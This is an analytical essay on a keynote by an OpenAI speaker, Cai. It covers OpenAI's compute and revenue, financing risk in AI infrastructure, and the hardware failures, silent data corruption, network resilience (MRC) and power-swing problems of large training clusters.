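The best evidence for a link between compute and revenue comes from OpenAI itself. Friar (2026) argued in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks" its available compute. She measured compute by the electric power of the data centres. Epoch AI has converted her figures into the equivalent number of H100 chips, and the last column shows revenue divided by that number.

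| Year | Capacity | H100-equivalents | Annualised revenue | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | about 100,000 | $2 billion | about $20,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | about 400,000 | $6 billion | about $15,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | about 1.7 million | over $20 billion | about $12,000 |

Revenue stayed close to $10 billion per gigawatt, consistent with Friar's argument. But newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so computing power grew about 17 times while revenue grew about 10 times. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 could be off by a quarter or more, but even at the low end of its range, revenue was only $16,000 per H100-equivalent. Since computing power also became cheaper, lower revenue per chip does not necessarily mean lower profit.

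Friar went further and wrote that more compute would have brought customers and revenue faster. Three annual figures cannot show this. Revenue pays for compute, and a company that expects more customers orders capacity in advance, so compute and revenue would rise together even if spare capacity attracted no customers.

The link between loss and revenue is even weaker. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose tenfold from 2023 to 2025, while pre-training loss fell by only about 0.02 a year, according to the trend Cotra and Denain fitted to losses OpenAI published in November 2026. Reinforcement learning, better products and wider adoption must explain most of the growth, and a scaling law for loss predicts none of them. A capable model also doesn't earn money automatically. *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing* (Estrada, 2026) reported Friar's view that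 most organisations were using very little of what AI could do.

By late 2026 OpenAI had shown that it could sell its products, but not that it could do so at a profit. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, up almost 50% from the second quarter. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion over the same period. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, but its revenue for the first nine months was about $22 billion.

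Anthropic's results are more favorable to Cai's argument. In the same quarter, it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, though its margin was 15% by its own adjusted measure. The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Still, a company can apparently sell frontier models on a very large scale and nearly cover its costs.

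OpenAI and Anthropic's sales do not have to pay for all the investment in AI. Together the two companies were earning about $108 billion a year, while Epoch AI expected the industry's investment in chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, a gap that appears to support the SemiWiki poster's worry. But the two companies used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of the rest runs other companies' products, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks.

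Lenders are increasingly financing new computing capacity, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, examines the risk. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank accepted that the boom was supporting economic growth but warned that borrowing on this scale left the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. That warning applies even if scaling laws hold, because the revenue from a model that improves as forecast can still be too small, or arrive too late, to repay a loan.

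ServeTheHome's annoyed reader had a point here. Cloud partners own nearly all the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use, and Friar has described partnering instead of owning as a way to keep OpenAI's balance sheet light. OpenAI has signed long contracts, so a slump would hurt it too, but the data centres' owners and their creditors would bear much of the loss. By July 2026 Friar was also more cautious than Cai had been, writing that the aim was to add capacity "against credible demand" rather than to build the most infrastructure.

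Even with strong demand, the growth rate Cai described cannot last long. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If the two leading companies kept up that pace from a combined share of 20%, they would be using about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that for the industry to quadruple its compute each year, total investment would have to more than double annually, even with better chips. Just doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, and Epoch AI thinks such growth is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. If investment stayed level, the stock of computing power would still grow for years, but much more slowly than the line on Cai's chart.

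## What did Cai ask hardware makers to build?

The more parts a training job uses, the more often one of them fails. Cai spent three slides on failures and one on power. The three on failures are headed "Cluster-Level RAS", which stands for reliability (how rarely hardware fails), availability (how much of the time it works) and serviceability (how easily technicians can repair it).

### Why a large cluster always has something broken

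If parts fail independently and at a steady rate, the mean time between failures (MTBF) of a group is the MTBF of one part divided by the number of parts. Suppose a cluster has 200,000 optical parts and each fails once in five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so one of them fails about every 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes.

Cai's slide puts the mean time between failures for optics "in minutes", before counting memory errors and failed boards. It does not give the cluster's size or define a failure. Meta had published fuller figures a month earlier for training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributes roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. According to Data Center Dynamics, switches and network cables caused only 35 of the interruptions, or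 one every 37 hours.

That is much longer than minutes, and cluster size explains only part of the difference. At Meta's rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still go about six hours between network interruptions. More likely, Cai was counting every fault in an optical part, perhaps including brief dropouts, while Meta counted only events that interrupted the job.

Meta also studied two older research clusters with 24,000 GPUs between them, in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024). Futuriom's *Clockwork.io Guarantees AI Training Uptime* (2026) quotes the study's projections of a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and every 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes, for one on 131,072. With eight times the GPUs, the time between failures is about an eighth as long. The projection for 131,072 GPUs is an extrapolation to a job more than five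 times the size of both clusters combined.

In synchronous training, a single failure can stop the whole job. If a GPU fails, its piece of the model is lost and the other GPUs sit idle. Operators then usually restart the job from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state, and lose the work done since it was saved. Good software limits these losses. Meta kept its effective training time above 90%, and Tom's Hardware reports that only three incidents needed significant manual work.

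### Errors that raise no alarm

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. *Resilient AI*, Rabinovitsj's slide deck on Meta's experience, gives the example of 1.1⁵³ coming out as 0 instead of about 156. Cai's slide describes such errors as "disturbingly common, and sometimes unreproducible". According to ServeTheHome's paraphrase, he added that they can be unreproducible even when engineers can isolate the GPU.

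The source of an error is hard to find during training because the chips combine their corrections to the model. One chip's wrong number therefore reaches every copy of the model, leaving no clean copy for comparison. An intermittent fault may also disappear when engineers rerun the calculation.

Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (2026). Monitoring the training loss can miss this corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that in many cases the loss looked normal while the corruption continued. In extreme cases, the same class of fault made the loss jump or the training collapse, depending on the machine and the location of the fault. The largest initial error is not always the most harmful. *TrainSDC* notes that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage.

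One remedy is to look for suspicious updates and redo the step. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, showed that this works on models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which are tiny compared with the models OpenAI trains on its clusters. Redoing a step helps most when the fault was momentary, since a permanently damaged chip can make the same mistake again.

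The writer of the newsletter Irrational Analysis wondered whether silent corruption came from the GPU's on-chip memory or from its logic and timing, and whether the new reliability engine in Nvidia's Blackwell chips would catch enough of it. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) points to logic as one source, because faults in unprotected logic can get past a GPU's otherwise robust protection. The study simulated faults in a model of a data-centre GPU, so it doesn't show how often each source causes corruption in practice.

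### Four requests about failure

Cai first asked hardware makers to minimise the cost of repair. His slide ranks five remedies, here with the cheapest at the top.

| Remedy | What happens |
|---|---|
| Exception | The program catches the error and carries on |
| Process restart | The program on that machine starts again |
| GPU reset | One GPU returns to a clean state |
| Node reboot | The whole server restarts, including its healthy GPUs |
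| RMA | A technician removes the part and returns it to the manufacturer |

Each step down the table takes more hardware out of service, or takes it out for longer. The slide's example is a failed write over the scale-up network, which software should ideally be able to handle as an exception. If the write crashes the program instead, the whole job can stop because of a problem that a retry might have solved.

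Cai's second request was to shrink the blast radius, the part of the system that stops working when one component fails. GPU memory can correct small errors but only detect larger ones. Cai wanted these larger errors to affect only the GPU whose memory contains them, even when GPUs share memory through a common fabric. Sharing makes this hard because another GPU may be reading the bad data when the error occurs.

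Cai also asked that link flaps, or repeated dropouts, not affect neighbouring ports. Irrational Analysis called this very difficult because a degraded link behaves like an oscillator and puts noise into the links beside it, through electromagnetic coupling or their shared power supply and ground. The writer suggested a more robust clock-recovery circuit, the part of a receiver that uses the incoming signal to set when each bit is read.

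Cai's third request was for graceful degradation, where damaged hardware keeps working at reduced capacity. For example, a machine could disable the faulty banks of its second-tier memory so that nobody has to send the part back. According to the slide, some failures are more worth a technician's time than others. ServeTheHome's reporter recognised the idea from the site's own hosting clusters. Graceful degradation works better for faults that reduce capacity than for faults that reduce speed, because one slow GPU holds up a whole synchronous job.

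Cai's last request was for validation that is automated, fast, extensive and possible in the field, with in-depth correctness checks when someone suspects a chip of silent corruption. Without a good test on site, an operator must either keep using a suspect chip or remove one that may be healthy. Meta already ran simpler checks before each job. Rabinovitsj describes software that counts the GPUs in each machine, replaces faulty devices, tests communication and runs a small training task with a known result. These checks should find dead or badly damaged parts, but a brief test can easily miss an intermittent fault.

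### A network that routes around failures

In 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and NVIDIA described a network protocol that deals with some of these problems. It is called Multipath Reliable Connection, or MRC, and it runs on the network between servers. The older standard, RoCE, sends each connection's data along a single path and, after a loss, resends everything from the missing packet onwards, as Sohan, Spada and colleagues (2026), in *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport*, explain. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, describe how the replacement works in OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters:

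1. Engineers split each network card's 800-gigabit connection into four or eight slower links. Each link leads to a separate network, or plane.
2. The sending card spreads the packets of one transfer over many paths, typically 128 to 256, across all the planes. Every packet carries its destination address in memory, so the receiving card can store packets in any order.
3. Switches mark packets that meet congestion. The receiving card reports the marks, and the sender avoids those paths for a while.
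4. When a packet is lost, the sender stops using its path and resends only that packet on another. Bypassing a failed path takes a few tens of microseconds.
5. Small probe packets keep testing the abandoned paths, which return to service once enough probes succeed.

The sending card writes the full path into each packet, so the switches no longer search for new routes. This also lets engineers find a broken link more easily.

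With eight planes, a card loses about 12% of its bandwidth when one of its links to a switch fails. If the card had a single large link, the same failure would cut it off. During a production job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical part on a switch made four links flap. Training slowed by about 25% for a minute, then returned to full speed without crashing. In another job, on 75,000 GPUs, engineers had to reboot switches in the second tier of the network four times. In the case Araujo and colleagues show, about a quarter of the connections lost packets, and throughput dipped when the switch failed but not when it rebooted.

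These results come from the companies that built MRC, which had no large cluster on which to compare it directly with RoCE. On 64 GPUs, RoCE with one connection generally reached half the possible speed in a common exchange pattern. RoCE was faster with 16 connections, but still slower than MRC with one. Random loss of 0.1% of packets hardly slowed MRC's large transfers. At 1% loss, MRC reached only about a third of the intended speed, which is enough to survive a short burst of loss but not to continue training.

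MRC also partly addresses Cai's request about neighbouring ports, though it does not stop the interference. Technicians repairing one link sometimes disturb the links beside it, and MRC then sends the traffic elsewhere. Flaps between switches now do so little harm that OpenAI gives their repair low priority. But if the optical part on the network card flaps, all its links drop together and the connections fail. Araujo and colleagues thank Cai in a long list of acknowledgements, which suggests that he had some part in the work but does not show that the keynote led to it.

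### Can failures stop clusters from growing?

MRC handles network faults, but GPUs will still fail. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* argues that checkpoints can keep the cost manageable. Frequent saving takes time away from training, while infrequent saving means repeating more work after a failure. The share of time lost is approximately

c/t + t/(2M)

where c is the time a save takes, t is the time between saves and M is the cluster's MTBF. On average a failure comes halfway between two saves, hence the 2. The loss is smallest when t = √(2cM).

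Meta's figures imply one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or one every three hours on Llama 3's cluster. If saving a checkpoint takes about 2.5 seconds, the best interval between saves is four minutes, which loses 2.1% of training time. Meta reported only that effective training time exceeded 90%, so the real loss, including restarts and maintenance, may have been several times larger.

A cluster of a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes. With the same save time, the formula gives an interval of 30 seconds between saves and a loss of about 17% of training time. Epoch AI's solution is to save each GPU's state in the memory of other GPUs, which would cut the save time to about 0.32 seconds and the loss to about 6%. It calculates that failures would come as fast as the cluster could save once it reached about 70 million GPUs with ordinary storage, or 560 million with GPU memory.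 Training would become very wasteful well before those sizes, but both are far larger than any existing cluster.

The formula leaves out restart time. Epoch AI estimates that restarting Llama 3 from ordinary storage would take about five minutes, which would leave a million-GPU cluster no time to train between failures. Epoch AI therefore assumes that spare servers are available and load their data from other GPUs' memory. If 20 servers fail each hour and each takes a day to replace, 480 spares would be enough, less than half a percent of the cluster.

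This supports Cai's emphasis on low-overhead recovery, because the optimistic result depends on it. The result does not cover silent corruption, which a checkpoint preserves if nobody notices the error before the next save.

### Making better use of power

Cai's power slide covers the shortage of power, then the jitter that synchronised training causes. The accelerators all draw high power while they calculate, then much less while they exchange results.

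Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of the power swing in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*. An H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts when busy and about 100 when idle. Including losses in the power supply, the load on the grid swings by 667 watts per GPU, or 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs. This is an upper bound, since GPUs do not go fully idle between calculations.

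The timing matters as well as the size. Groups of generators on a large grid naturally oscillate against each other, roughly once every 1.4 to 10 seconds, and training steps can last about as long. If the two periods match, the oscillation grows. In a simulated test grid with weak damping, the largest safe cluster at the worst step length had 66,900 GPUs. Changing the step length by less than a second reduced the disturbance by a factor of 7.4 without new hardware.

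Meta tried another remedy on a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GPUs, described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026). The team filled the dips in power with dummy calculations that could draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. This removed the training pulses and slowed training by less than 3%, though it wastes electricity. The team considered starting the dummy calculations only when power readings fell, but the site's monitoring was too slow.

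The two items Cai listed as a "need" were fast measurement and out-of-band power management, which uses a control channel separate from the main system. Irrational Analysis thought firmware and extra chips on the circuit board could provide this control, but expected that making the measurements both fast and accurate would be very difficult. Small manufacturing differences between components distort current readings, and a cluster has to synchronise thousands of them. Meta also had trouble with accuracy, as its power supplies consistently reported more power than the racks were using.

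The newsletter's writer asked whether Cai needed readings within 10 milliseconds or 200, which depends on what the readings are for. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) report in *EasyRider* that an H100's power can fall by 80% within milliseconds, so even readings within 10 milliseconds may come too late to catch the start of a swing. Readings used to keep a circuit breaker from tripping can be slower, and Meta's controller for that job averages its readings over seven seconds.

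EasyRider smooths power swings without relying on software to react to them. Capacitors and inductors absorb the fastest changes, while a battery in the rack charges when demand drops and discharges when it rises. Power demand on the grid then changes gradually, over 30 seconds or more. The prototype handles 10 kilowatts, but modern AI racks can draw more than 100.

Cai's slide lists one "want", "dynamic power sloshing", which means shifting power between components as their needs change. This could help use power that would otherwise be wasted. Ardestani and colleagues found that uneven distribution could leave up to 10% of their site's power unused. But shifting power between individual GPUs can slow synchronous training, because the GPU that loses power holds up all the others. When a power device nears its limit, Meta therefore gradually lowers the power cap for all the racks it feeds.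 Meta also projected that capping each GPU at 1,000 watts instead of 1,200 would slow it by only 5%. The power saved could run more GPUs, raising the site's total output by 9%.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip reflects the same power shortage, though it is designed for inference, while most of Cai's requests stemmed from training jobs. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says OpenAI designs for performance per watt because data-centre power limits it more than money or floor space. The architecture concept dates from late 2024, according to ServeTheHome (2026), and OpenAI took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. The concept came soon after the keynote, but the power shortage alone gave OpenAI enough reason to build such a chip.
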